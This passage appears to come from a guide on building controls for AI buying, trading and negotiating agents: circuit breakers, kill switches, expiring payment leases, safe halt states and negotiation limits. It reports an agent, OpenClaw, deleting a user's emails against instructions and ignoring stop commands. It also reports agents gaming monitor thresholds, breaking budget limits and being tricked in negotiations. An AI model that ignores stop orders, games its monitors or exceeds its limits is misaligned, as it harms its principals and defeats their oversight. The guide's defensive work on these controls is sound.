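The magnet effect matters most when many participants share the same halt. Other buyers won't rush to order paper bags because one shop's breaker is about to trip. But a single agent could still work around a threshold it knows about, for instance by combining six small orders into a large one to stay under a limit on the number of orders. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends hiding the details of monitoring from agents to prevent such gaming. An agent may still infer the threshold from repeated halts, so the owner also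 needs a cap on each order.

### When many agents sell together

A breaker on one agent may not prevent harm from hundreds of agents acting at once. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the September 2026 study by Wang and Saxena, simulates this.

The researchers first measured how three language models trade. They showed each model 108 market situations, three times each, and asked whether to buy, sell or hold. Half the situations included an unsourced headline that the authorities were investigating the company's accounts. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash sold every time they saw this headline, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77 percent of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

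Without the headline, the models behaved differently. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it had already lost money, while Gemini sometimes bought when prices dropped.

Tests based on famous hoaxes can make a model look more careful than it is. When Gemini saw a false 2013 news post about an attack on "Barack Obama", it sold in 28 percent of cases, and most of its other replies identified the post as a hoax or mentioned the hack behind it. When the post said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96 percent of cases.

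Wang and Saxena then simulated a market for a single stock worth $100 a share, with agents that followed these measured patterns. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, the time a popular trading agent took in their tests. Other simulated traders bought when the price fell below $100 and sold when it rose above. The researchers tested three shocks: the fake headline, a large but manageable sale by an outsider, and an outside crash about as large as the one in 2010.

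They also tested two main controls. The *fast path* freezes new orders for ten minutes when the price falls within one minute by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute movement. It acts without waiting for a language model. The *hard limits* cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3 percent of the value of a full position.

The table shows the average maximum fall in the share price with 400 DeepSeek agents, except in the first row.

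| Controls | Fake headline | Outsider's sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| US single-stock pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast path and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Together, the fast path and hard limits prevented the crashes that agents caused. They didn't prevent the crash that began outside the agents, but they stopped the agents from making it worse. Requiring a second source for the headline also stopped the agents from reacting to it, but had no effect on the two shocks that began with price changes.

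Much of the damage came from how quickly the agents sold. The 400 agents held 120,000 shares in total, the same number the outsider sold. The outsider spread the sale over ten minutes, and with no agents in the market, the price fell 2.6 percent. After the fake headline, the agents sold within about four minutes, faster than other traders could absorb the shares.

The US pause for single stocks never triggered in 300 runs with the fake headline. Its rule compares the price with the average over the previous five minutes and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of a set band for 15 seconds. The agents' sales pulled that average down along with the price. The shop's comparison with the last price paid has the same weakness.

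When many agents trade in the same market, it is safer to stop an agent from trading than to make it sell. A common safeguard, the stop-loss, sells a position when its price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents stop-losses set at a 3 percent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses, and those sales triggered still more.

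Halting could trap people in a falling investment, so the researchers tested a case of genuine bad news, in which the share's real value fell 8 percent. Without controls, the agents drove the price about 10 percent below its new value, and their principals did worse than they would have by holding their shares. With both controls, the price settled close to the new value.

The controls also caused false alarms. In an hour with no shock, the fast path halted a market of 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and a market of 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because Gemini's purchases moved the price more. Raising the trigger from three standard deviations to five reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5 and weakened protection only slightly. As with the shop's CUSUM, a higher threshold can be worthwhile if it adds little delay.

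The size of the crashes depends on the simulated market, which is fairly thin. In a market five times deeper, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a headline crash. The simulation also guarantees a recovery that real investors might not get, because the share's true value stays at $100 after the fake headline and traders are always ready to buy below it. The main result for the controls depended less on the market. Across 15 versions of it, the fast path and hard limits kept price falls within 1.1 percentage points of those in a market without agents.

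### Why agents on one model fail together

Suppose five shops each have an agent with a 1 percent chance of going into a loop on a given day. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five loop on the same day is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, but if all five use the same model and the same faulty stock service, the chance could be close to 1 percent.

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice when they see the same information, because they share training and blind spots. They may also read the same news feed and act on similar schedules. Their mistakes can therefore coincide even if the agents never communicate.

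Giving agents different personalities offers limited protection. After the fake headline, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in about 90 percent of runs. When Wang and Saxena divided the agents among five types of investor, such as a cautious retiree and a day trader, that share fell to 4 percent, but 400 agents divided the same way still crashed the market in every run. Mixing the three models reduced the harm from the outside crash because Luna didn't sell in response to price changes. Headline crashes still happened, because all three models sold on the headline.

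Varying the agents' timing helped more. When each agent followed its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of headline runs, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97 percent.

People can make the same mistake without AI. Aldridge and Krawciw point to August 2007, when one or more large investment funds had to sell shares quickly and caused losses at other funds that had similar portfolios but no formal connection to them. In their simulation of two agents crowding into similar trades, the risk of a joint fall in value rises from 39.2 to 79.3 percent. The data are synthetic, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate the risk in a real market.

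### Halting a whole group of agents

If agents can fail together, someone may need to halt them all at once. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues proposed breakers for a controlled online market in which AI agents trade with one another. Signals that could trip them include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast.

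The market's operator responds in tiers, first slowing particular agents or parts of the market by limiting their requests or charging more for each transaction. If that isn't enough, the operator can pause all non-essential agent activity. After any halt, someone analyzes the problem, and full operation resumes only once the operator has identified it and, if necessary, contained it.

Slowing a few agents first makes sense because a full halt also stops useful work. Research on stock exchanges suggests that even a narrow halt may protect others. In *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, Brugler and Linton (2014) find that suspending trading in one share may not improve trading in that share but can help stop trouble from spreading to other shares in a falling market.

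A halt also has to cover work that an agent has delegated to other agents. If the shop's agent has asked a sub-agent to buy labels, the sub-agent may keep buying after the first agent is stopped. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the operator to keep track of delegated tasks so that it can interrupt them.

The proposal doesn't give numerical thresholds or test the tiers. Its halts also depend on an operator with power over the whole market, and agents buying from ordinary websites have no such operator.

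A company that supplies the same agent to many shops could still run a limited version. Suppose it supplies 1,000 shops, each with a breaker that gives one false alarm per 10,000 hours. If the false alarms are independent, the company will see one about every ten hours. Three in the same hour would happen by chance only about once in nine months, so they would strongly suggest a shared fault. The company could then slow orders at all 1,000 shops while it looked for the cause, before most of the shops' own breakers had tripped.

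## Deciding what happens after a halt

When a breaker trips, the agent is often partway through a job, and stopping there can leave the principal worse off than letting it finish. The earlier options agent, for example, sells a put and then buys a protective one. If it halts between the two trades, the principal could lose up to $9,900 instead of $400. Buying the protective put first avoids this, because the principal could then lose only what they paid for that put. A designer can check any job with several steps by working out what the principal would own and owe if the agent stopped after each one.

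Suppose the shop's agent has paid a $200 deposit on a stall at a Saturday market, and the other $300 is due by 6 p.m. If the agent halts at 5 p.m. and nobody else pays the balance, the shop loses the deposit. A halted agent can also miss deadlines for getting out of a deal, such as canceling a free trial before the charges start or returning unwanted paper bags while the supplier still accepts them.

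### Five safe states

The owner has to choose a safe state in advance, since the halt may come at night. Suppose the breaker trips at 5 p.m. The agent has paid $60 for paper bags, has a $60 order for cleaning supplies queued in the payment software, and is negotiating for $180 of takeaway cups. The cup supplier's offer expires at 6 p.m.

| Safe state | Paid: paper bags | Pending: cleaning supplies | Under negotiation: cups |
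|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze everything | The bags arrive as usual | The order stays in the queue | The offer lapses at 6 p.m. |
| Cancel what is pending | The bags arrive as usual | The software deletes the order | The software sends a prepared refusal |
| Close positions | The software returns the bags for a $6 fee | The software deletes the order | The software sends a prepared refusal |
| Continue with reduced powers | The bags arrive, but the agent can't buy more | The order goes out if the owner approved the supplier earlier | The agent can ask for more time but can't accept |
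| Hand over to a person | The owner keeps or returns the bags | The owner releases or deletes the order | The owner replies, if awake and free |

A freeze is the easiest response to build and test, but deadlines can still pass during it, and the options agent would still be missing its put. Cancelling pending orders prevents further spending, but one of those orders may be for something the shop needs.

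Closing positions makes sense mainly for market trades whose losses could keep growing, but it can make those losses worse, as stop-losses did in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

An agent with reduced powers can keep doing useful work, and some bridge contracts, which move assets between blockchains, also have a reduced mode. But the agent may still have the fault that caused the halt, so it should keep only powers that can do little harm. Handing over to a person brings in knowledge the software lacks, but the agent's task then has to wait for that person to respond.

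The shop would probably do best with a mixture. It can let the bags arrive, leave the cleaning order in the queue, have ordinary software ask the cup supplier for another day, and send the owner a list of all three. The list, like the spending count, has to come from records kept outside the agent.

### When the safety check itself fails

If the breaker loses the data it needs, it can fail closed and block every order, or fail open and allow them all. Similarly, a fire exit should unlock in a power cut, while a bank vault should stay locked. The right choice depends on which mistake would do more harm, so an owner can choose differently for different actions.

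Payments should normally fail closed. Buying cleaning supplies two hours late costs the shop almost nothing, while two hours of the paper-bag loop would cost $7,200. A check that fails open also gives an attacker a reason to crash it.

Actions that reduce the principal's exposure, such as cancelling an order, buying the missing protective put or alerting the owner, should usually fail open. Perhaps the standing bread order should too. Suppose the bread costs $80 a day, and a day without sandwiches loses $400 in sales. If the bakery accepts only one order a day, at a fixed size and price, letting that order through unchecked risks at most $80 a day.

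### A simple controller that can take over

Aircraft engineers have to solve a harder version of this problem, because a plane can't stop in mid-flight. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described *Simplex*, a design in which a simple, checked controller takes over from a more capable one that nobody can fully check.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two programs that sort lists: a slow one that its programmers have proved correct, and a faster, unproven one. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, change or delete any, and gives it a time limit. If it finishes on time and a quick check confirms that the list is in order, the system uses its answer. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list, so the final answer is always right, whatever errors the fast program contains.

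Most decisions are harder to check than a sorted list. Flight software may be unable to tell whether a steering command is correct, but it can predict whether the plane would still be stable afterwards. A Simplex system therefore rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler backup based on the older 747's control rules. The main controller is supposed to keep the plane within the range that the backup can handle.

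The shop's backup could be a short program, with no AI model, that buys fixed amounts of bread, milk and other essentials on fixed days. If these cost $200 a day and the owner is never out of reach for more than three days, the backup needs $600. The payment software would refuse any order from the agent that would leave less than $600 in the account. This keeps the shop open, but without other controls, an agent caught in the paper-bag loop could still spend about $19,400 of the $20,000, so the owner also needs the cap and the breaker.

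Sha lists three properties that designers need to verify:

- **Protection.** Faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part. The shop's agent must not be able to edit the list of essentials or spend the reserve.
- **Timeliness.** The simple part runs when it has to, which for the shop means before the bakery's deadline.
- **Fault tolerance.** The simple part still works despite the faults that the design is meant to handle.

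A backup that read the shop's stock figures would fail the third test, because it would use the same frozen number and might buy paper bags too. Ordering by the calendar will waste some bread on quiet days, but it doesn't depend on the stock system.

The owner should also review the backup's fixed amounts from time to time, since a bad default can itself cause losses. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, a trading program's default price led to trades far from the market rate.

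### Stopping an agent that doesn't cooperate

None of these safe states is dependable if the agent has to carry out the stop. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, was using an agent called OpenClaw to sort email. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway.

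The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the agent's working memory, and by Yue's account, the compression dropped the instruction to wait. Yue had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but wasn't sure whether any remained.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue twice told the agent to stop, in different words. In a post quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026), Yue describes being unable to stop it by phone and running to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". Shutting down the agent's processes there stopped it.

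OpenClaw has a stop command that doesn't rely on the model's judgement. The *FAQ* lists 20 English phrases, such as "stop" and "please stop", that abort a task when the user sends one as a separate message. By default, any other message sent during a task goes to the model as guidance, so a user who words the request differently relies on the model to obey. The list had six single words until a code change, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, added longer phrases. That helps, but someone in a panic shouldn't have to remember the right wording. For some background processes, the FAQ tells users to ask the agent to run the command that ends them, which is little use when the agent isn't following instructions.

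The shop's owner needs a stop that works at the enforcement point, such as freezing the agent's card or bank login. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system designed on the assumption that an attacker may already control the agent. The agent can only propose actions, and a separate program that it can't change decides whether to carry them out. Fokou bypassed the AI model and sent 280 test attacks directly to this program, which blocked 98.9 percent of them in its default settings and all of them in its strictest settings. Fokou both built and tested the software, so an independent attacker might find more gaps.

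Recent products halt agents at different points outside the agent itself. The AI Kill Switch from the security company CrowdStrike (2026) blocks an agent's access to its AI model. The agent can't plan new purchases without the model, but a payment system could still send orders already in its queue. CrowdStrike also sells a service that can revoke an agent's access rights when it detects misuse.

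NVIDIA's OpenShell software runs each agent in a closed environment and enforces rules from outside it. NVIDIA also makes a separate chip, BlueField, which the company says keeps enforcing security rules even if an attacker takes over the main computer.

Buyers should check which advertised stops already work. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the November launch included the block on model access, but CrowdStrike had not yet released the ability to shut down an agent on the computer where it runs.

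### Permission that expires

Many stops work only if somebody triggers them in time. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 418 IT and security professionals, which found that only 11 percent of organisations automatically blocked an agent that overstepped.

The owner can set up the agent to stop unless something keeps it going. The agent gets a short-lived payment credential, and a separate program called a *watchdog* renews it while everything looks normal. If the watchdog finds a problem, crashes or loses its connection, the credential expires and the agent can no longer pay.

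Computer scientists call a temporary permission of this kind a *lease*. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed it to keep copies of shared files consistent across a network, and found that short leases limit the effect of failures. *Lease*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, describes a version in which the computer that holds the lease also renews it. If that computer crashes, the renewals stop and the lease runs out. But an agent stuck in a loop could keep renewing its own lease, so the watchdog has to be separate from the agent.

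The watchdog also lets the owner calculate the worst loss in advance. Suppose the credential lasts for a time *L* after each renewal, and the watchdog takes a time *n* to notice a fault. The last renewal comes no later than *n* after the fault begins, so:

worst loss ≤ *r* × (*n* + *L*) + *P* + *C*

This is the earlier estimate with *L* replacing *s*, the time it takes to stop the agent. The owner sets *L* directly, but *s* depends on how quickly someone can reach the agent. As before, *r* is the rate of loss, *P* covers open positions and *C* covers later commitments.

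Suppose the shop's credential lasts 15 minutes. The watchdog renews it every four minutes if the stock system has updated in the past ten minutes. When the stock system freezes at 4 p.m., the last renewal comes no later than 4:10, and the credential expires by 4:25. At one $60 order a minute, the loop costs at most $1,500, compared with $20,000 overnight if nobody intervenes. With the token bucket as well, it costs $600.

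A shorter lease would reduce the loss but cause more false halts. The current lease survives two missed renewals in a row, so a brief network fault wouldn't interrupt the shop's purchasing. A one-minute lease would need much more frequent renewals.

The calculation holds only if the bank or payment gateway uses its own clock to check the credential's expiry time before every payment. The agent must also have no other way to pay and no way to renew the credential on its own. Any queued orders must expire when the credential does.

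The backup controller shouldn't start too early, either. RAMCloud's *Distributed Leases*, a design note for a data-storage system, describes "zombie" servers that keep answering requests after the system has replaced them. The shop could similarly end up with two buyers if the backup starts before the agent's credential has expired.

### Restarting safely

Any employee should be able to halt the shop's agent, but only the owner should be able to restart it. An unnecessary halt usually just delays a few orders, while restarting too early can bring back the original fault. With CrowdStrike's kill switch, a person must also decide when to restore an agent's access (Subin, 2026, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch*). In a larger firm, the person who decides on a restart shouldn't have a sales target that depends on getting the agent running again.

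Before restarting the agent, the owner needs to find out:

- what tripped the breaker, and whether the cause is still there
- which orders went out, according to the bank and the suppliers
- which orders and payments are still waiting
- whether the agent's memory contains false data or an attacker's instructions

The agent's own explanation isn't enough to decide what happens after a halt. After deleting Yue's emails, OpenClaw apologized, promised it wouldn't happen again, and wrote a rule about getting approval into a memory file. Tom's Hardware notes that data in this file survives compression, so the new rule may last longer than the original instruction did. But the rule is still an instruction, and the agent may not follow it.

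The owner can then test the agent in a half-open state, as long as the test would reveal the fault. A successful test order proves little, because every order in the paper-bag loop went through too. A safer first test is to let the agent propose orders for an hour while the payment software blocks them all, so no money is spent. If the agent tries to order the same bags twice, the fault is still there.

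If the agent passes, the owner can raise its cap in stages, perhaps to $120 on the first day and $360 on the second, before restoring the normal limits. A fault that reappears on the first day can waste only $120. But the trial has to last long enough for the fault to reappear. Mona, the café agent, took two days to place its ten duplicate orders.

Automatic restarts are reasonable for short outages, such as a supplier's website going down. For other faults, they can repeat the damage. Suppose the shop's breaker trips at 5 p.m. and then allows one $60 test order every 15 minutes. If each test buys more paper bags before the breaker trips again, the shop has wasted another $3,600 by 8 a.m. If the wait starts at 15 minutes and doubles after each failure, only five tests run in that time, costing $300. The owner could also allow just two automatic restarts, which would limit the waste to $120,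 and require a person to approve the next.

### Running drills

The owner can find out whether these controls work by triggering them deliberately, using small sums.

| What to trigger | What to time | What a failed drill looks like |
|---|---|---|
| An employee halts the agent by phone while the owner is out | How long until the payment software refuses an order | The employee can't log in, or the stop needs a reply from the agent |
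| The owner switches off the watchdog | How long until payments stop | The agent can still pay after 15 minutes |
| Someone sends a $60 order straight to the payment software during a halt | How long until the owner gets an alert | The order goes through |
| An employee halts the agent with one order paid, one pending and one under negotiation | How long until the owner has a list of all three | An offer lapses before anyone knows about it |
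| The owner leaves the agent off overnight | How long until the backup orders bread | The bakery gets no order, or gets two |

The first drill measures *s*, the time it takes to stop the agent. The earlier estimate of a $4,500 loss from the paper-bag loop assumed 15 minutes. If stopping the agent takes 40 minutes in the drill, the estimated loss rises to $6,000, and the owner should find a faster way to stop the agent or plan for the larger loss.

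A drill also has to resemble the agent's normal working conditions. Yue's test inbox was too small to trigger the compression that caused the problem, so weeks of success there showed little about how the agent would behave with a full one. The shop should test the agent with its usual amount of stored data and run some drills unannounced, including outside opening hours, because an owner who is expecting a test at 11 a.m. will respond much faster than one who is asleep.

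The owner should repeat the drills after any change to the agent, its tools or the payment software. A new payment method, for example, could let the agent keep buying after the owner freezes the old card.

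## Setting limits for agents that negotiate

A spending cap works because every payment passes through something that can block it, but a negotiating agent can commit its principal before any money moves. If a shop's agent writes "agreed, $240 for the cups" to a supplier, the shop may owe $240 even though nobody has asked the bank to pay. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, supports this result in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national laws. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed what the software did to form it.

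The other side also adapts. In *Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023), members of the public haggled with ChatGPT over a used car, and some tricked it into agreeing to absurd prices. Even an honest supplier adjusts its offers to what it learns. A negotiating limit therefore has to stay secret, because a supplier that knows the most the shop would pay for cups has little reason to accept less. Knowing the shop's spending cap, by contrast, doesn't help a supplier get past it.

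### One negotiation, step by step

Suppose the shop needs 3,000 takeaway cups by Friday. Another supplier lists the same cups at $180 but can't deliver until Monday, and running out over the weekend would cost the shop about $60 in profit. Buying from the other supplier would cost about $240 in all. That is the shop's *walk-away price*, the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal.

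The owner enters the $240 limit in the purchasing software, outside the model, and doesn't tell the agent, so the agent can't reveal it. The agent gets a target of $175 and a delivery date. It shouldn't be able to read the stock figures, because a supplier who finds out that the shop is about to run out of cups can guess that the shop would pay more.

Next, the owner makes the agent's offers non-binding. Before the talks start, the shop tells the supplier that the agent can only draft a deal, and that only an order number from the purchasing software commits the shop. Telling only the agent isn't enough, because a supplier who doesn't know about the restriction may reasonably rely on what the agent writes. Article 7 of the Model Law lets the two sides agree on a procedure for deciding which party an automated message is attributed to, so the owner should get the supplier's agreement in writing.

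When the agents reach a draft deal, the software compares its price with the walk-away price and with a *price band*, a range around a price from an independent source. In this example, the owner centers the band on the other supplier's price of $180 and allows 10 percent either way.

| Price in the draft | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Below $162 | Holds the draft until the owner has checked the goods and quantity |
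| $162 to $198 | Issues an order number, if the spending caps allow it |
| Above $198, up to $240 | Asks the owner, and lets the draft lapse if there is no reply |
| Above $240 | Refuses |

The band matters most when the shop is in a hurry. With only a walk-away limit, the software would let the agent pay $240 for cups that normally cost $180. The band's lower edge catches other faults, such as a draft for 300 cups instead of 3,000.

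Suppose the supplier's agent opens at $290 and the shop's agent offers $165. They move to $250 and $190, then agree on $225. The software holds the draft agreement and sends the owner both suppliers' prices and the time the offer expires, 6 p.m. Accepting would leave the shop $15 better off than waiting until Monday, but the owner would have to make an exception to the $200 cap on single orders. If the owner doesn't reply by 6 p.m., there is no deal. That is a sensible default because missing the deal would cost the shop only $15, whereas a bad deal could cost much more.

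The owner also caps the talks at ten rounds and restricts how many drafts the software will check. The supplier can learn something about the dollar limit from each answer. Suppose the supplier guesses that it lies between $180 and $300 and gets the agent to submit one draft after another, each at the middle of the remaining range. After five answers, the supplier would know the limit to within $4. If the software checks a single draft and gives no reason for refusing it, the supplier learns far less, but the shop will lose some deals that a second attempt would have saved.

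A check on price alone can miss other concessions. The supplier might offer $170 if the shop takes the same delivery every month for a year. As with the spending cap, the software should count the full $2,040. It can calculate this from an order form with fixed fields for price, quantity, delivery charges and duration. The form should also state that it replaces anything the agents promised each other in conversation.

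Secrecy can keep both sides from a better deal, because each may know something that would improve it for both. One remedy is to share that information after agreeing on a price. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a fictional web domain. In one group, an AI model then interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both accepted 87 percent of the time, and the revisions rarely changed the price.

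Yang and Nyarko explain that a buyer's deadline is useful to the seller only until they agree on a price. Their participants weren't competing with each other for bonuses, so real buyers and sellers may share less. Still, once the shop has its order number, the agent could safely say that cups will run out on Saturday and ask for the first 500 to come early. Any revised order would have to pass the same check.

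### How often agents break their limits

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when only instructions hold an agent to its limit. The tests used 50 products from a set of 100 real ones that included cars, electronics and homes. Each of nine AI models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated.

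Each buyer had one of five budgets: 20 percent above retail, the retail price, halfway between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, or 20 percent below wholesale. Buyers had instructions to reject anything over budget, and sellers had instructions to reject anything below cost. Talks that reached 30 rounds ended without a deal. The table gives the share of all negotiations in which each model broke its limit.

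| Model | As buyer, paid over budget | As seller, sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages understate the problem for a buyer on a tight budget. Models overspent only at the three budgets below the retail price, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in nearly 20 percent of those negotiations. At the lowest budget, no price could satisfy both sides, so the right result was no deal. Some agents made deals anyway, and every one broke at least one side's limit.

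A model can also be more reliable in one role than the other. o4-mini was the least likely to sell below cost, but as a buyer it overspent more often than five of the other models, so an owner should test an agent in the role it will have.

When given a generous budget, four of the nine models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models) sometimes paid more than the retail price. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of the conversations and found that this often happened after the seller asked about the buyer's budget. Many buyers revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary. Sellers then based their offers on that figure, even when it was above the list price, and buyers accepted without objecting.

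Buyers with more money bargained less, even below the retail price. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets with the largest and smallest discounts. Part of this gap is automatic, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. But Zhu and colleagues also saw buyers with high budgets accept the seller's price as soon as it was within their budget.

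Some negotiations deadlocked, with the agents reaching round 30 without agreeing or walking away, often because the buyer kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one. Deadlocks were most common when weaker models acted as buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. A round limit caps the compute that such negotiations use.

These models are now old, and the model used to judge whether a buyer had accepted, and at what price, may have misread some conversations. Newer results suggest that the best models rarely accept a deal that loses money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, the middle group in 0.6 percent and the strongest in 0.0 percent. Liang and Xu conclude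 that weaker models need an automatic profit check.

Even the strongest models benefit from a check. Every agent in the study had the formulas for working out its profit, but an agent in a real shop may be given the wrong stock figure or no delivery charge. A check takes almost no resources to run and would rarely interrupt a model that makes no such errors.

An agent can avoid losses and still get a poor price. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent of the gains from trade when it sold to models from other companies. The result also depended heavily on how costly the agents' instructions made delay appear. An agent's owner can choose this, but the best choice varied by model and role, so telling every agent to be patient won't always work.

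People may not notice that their agent is getting them worse prices. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week, with a budget of $100 each and without approving individual deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic secretly gave some people its smallest model, Haiku 4.5, and others its strongest at the time, Opus 4.5.

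For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred Haiku's deals. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices.

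An owner therefore can't judge an agent by whether its deals seem fair, and needs outside prices for comparison. The opening offer is a poor substitute. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), models bargained against copies of themselves, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price, with correlations of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the shop judged its agent by the discount from the supplier's opening offer of $290, a price of $225 would look like a success.

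### Agreeing beforehand on a milder breakdown

Two agents that each hold out for a good deal can both end up with nothing, or with something worse. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) propose in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* that the principals agree in advance to make such a clash less harmful. A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one side better off and neither side worse off. It is *safe* if this holds no matter how the agents would have bargained, so the principals don't have to agree on who would have won.

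In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each sends a representative who can demand it or yield. If both representatives demand it, the countries go to war. The countries can instead agree to send their representatives without armies, so that a clash does no harm. Each pair of numbers below gives the outcome's value to country A, then to country B.

| A's choice | B's choice | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
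|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Demand | Yield | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Yield | Demand | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Yield | Yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Besides disarming, each country tells its representative to treat a clash as though it were still worth −3. Otherwise, both representatives would see a clash as harmless and always demand the desert. With this instruction, they face the same choice as before and should make the same demands, but a clash no longer hurts anyone.

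For this to work, the instructions must be binding and visible to both sides. Each side's instructions must also take effect only if the other side gives matching ones. Otherwise, one country could disarm and the other could invade it. Finally, the representatives must bargain in the new situation exactly as they would have in the old one.

That last condition may be hard for language models to meet. When Liang and Xu limited agents to exchanging numerical offers, with the same profits at stake, the buyer's average share of the gains rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent with GPT-5-mini. If the form of the talks can change the result this much, changing what a clash really means could too.

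Suppose a shop and the bakery that supplies it use agents to renegotiate the price of a standing bread order once a year. If the talks fail, deliveries stop, which costs the shop $400 a day in sales and the bakery an $80 order. The owners could agree that after a breakdown, deliveries will continue at the old price for two weeks while the owners talk directly, which both would prefer to having deliveries stop.

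The main objection is that making a failed negotiation less harmful can lead agents to demand more. If the bakery wants a higher price, the shop's agent can now refuse any increase and keep the old price for two weeks. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on these agreements, discusses a possible answer, in which each side takes part only if the other makes the same demands it would have made without the agreement. But a bakery can't inspect the shop's AI model to check what the shop's agent would have demanded. Keeping the extension short at least limits what either side can gain by stalling.

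The sides may also insist on different improvements. The bakery might want deliveries to continue at a price halfway to its new demand, which would give the owners another point to dispute.

Researchers have found ways to apply the idea more widely. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the agents bargain as usual and switch to a result better for both only if they clash. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets the principals promise each other payments. In one example, a clash worth −9 to each side becomes one worth −2, without making any other result worse for either side. In randomly generated games, payments made such agreements possible much more often. These are mathematical results and don't show how real purchasing agents would behave.

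### Who bears an unexpected deal

If a bad deal gets past every check, the principal may want to cancel it. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how difficult that can be. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also made most of the standing offers on it, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, so it stopped placing offers to trade ether for bitcoin.

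Over the next six days, offers dwindled. On April 19, the exchange's software flagged two customers who might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The best remaining offers came from a trading firm, B2C2. Its software had too few market prices to work with, so it used a default its programmer had set of 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04.

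The exchange made 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate, taking 3,092.5 bitcoin from the two customers in return for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. The customers didn't have that much bitcoin, so their balances went negative. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

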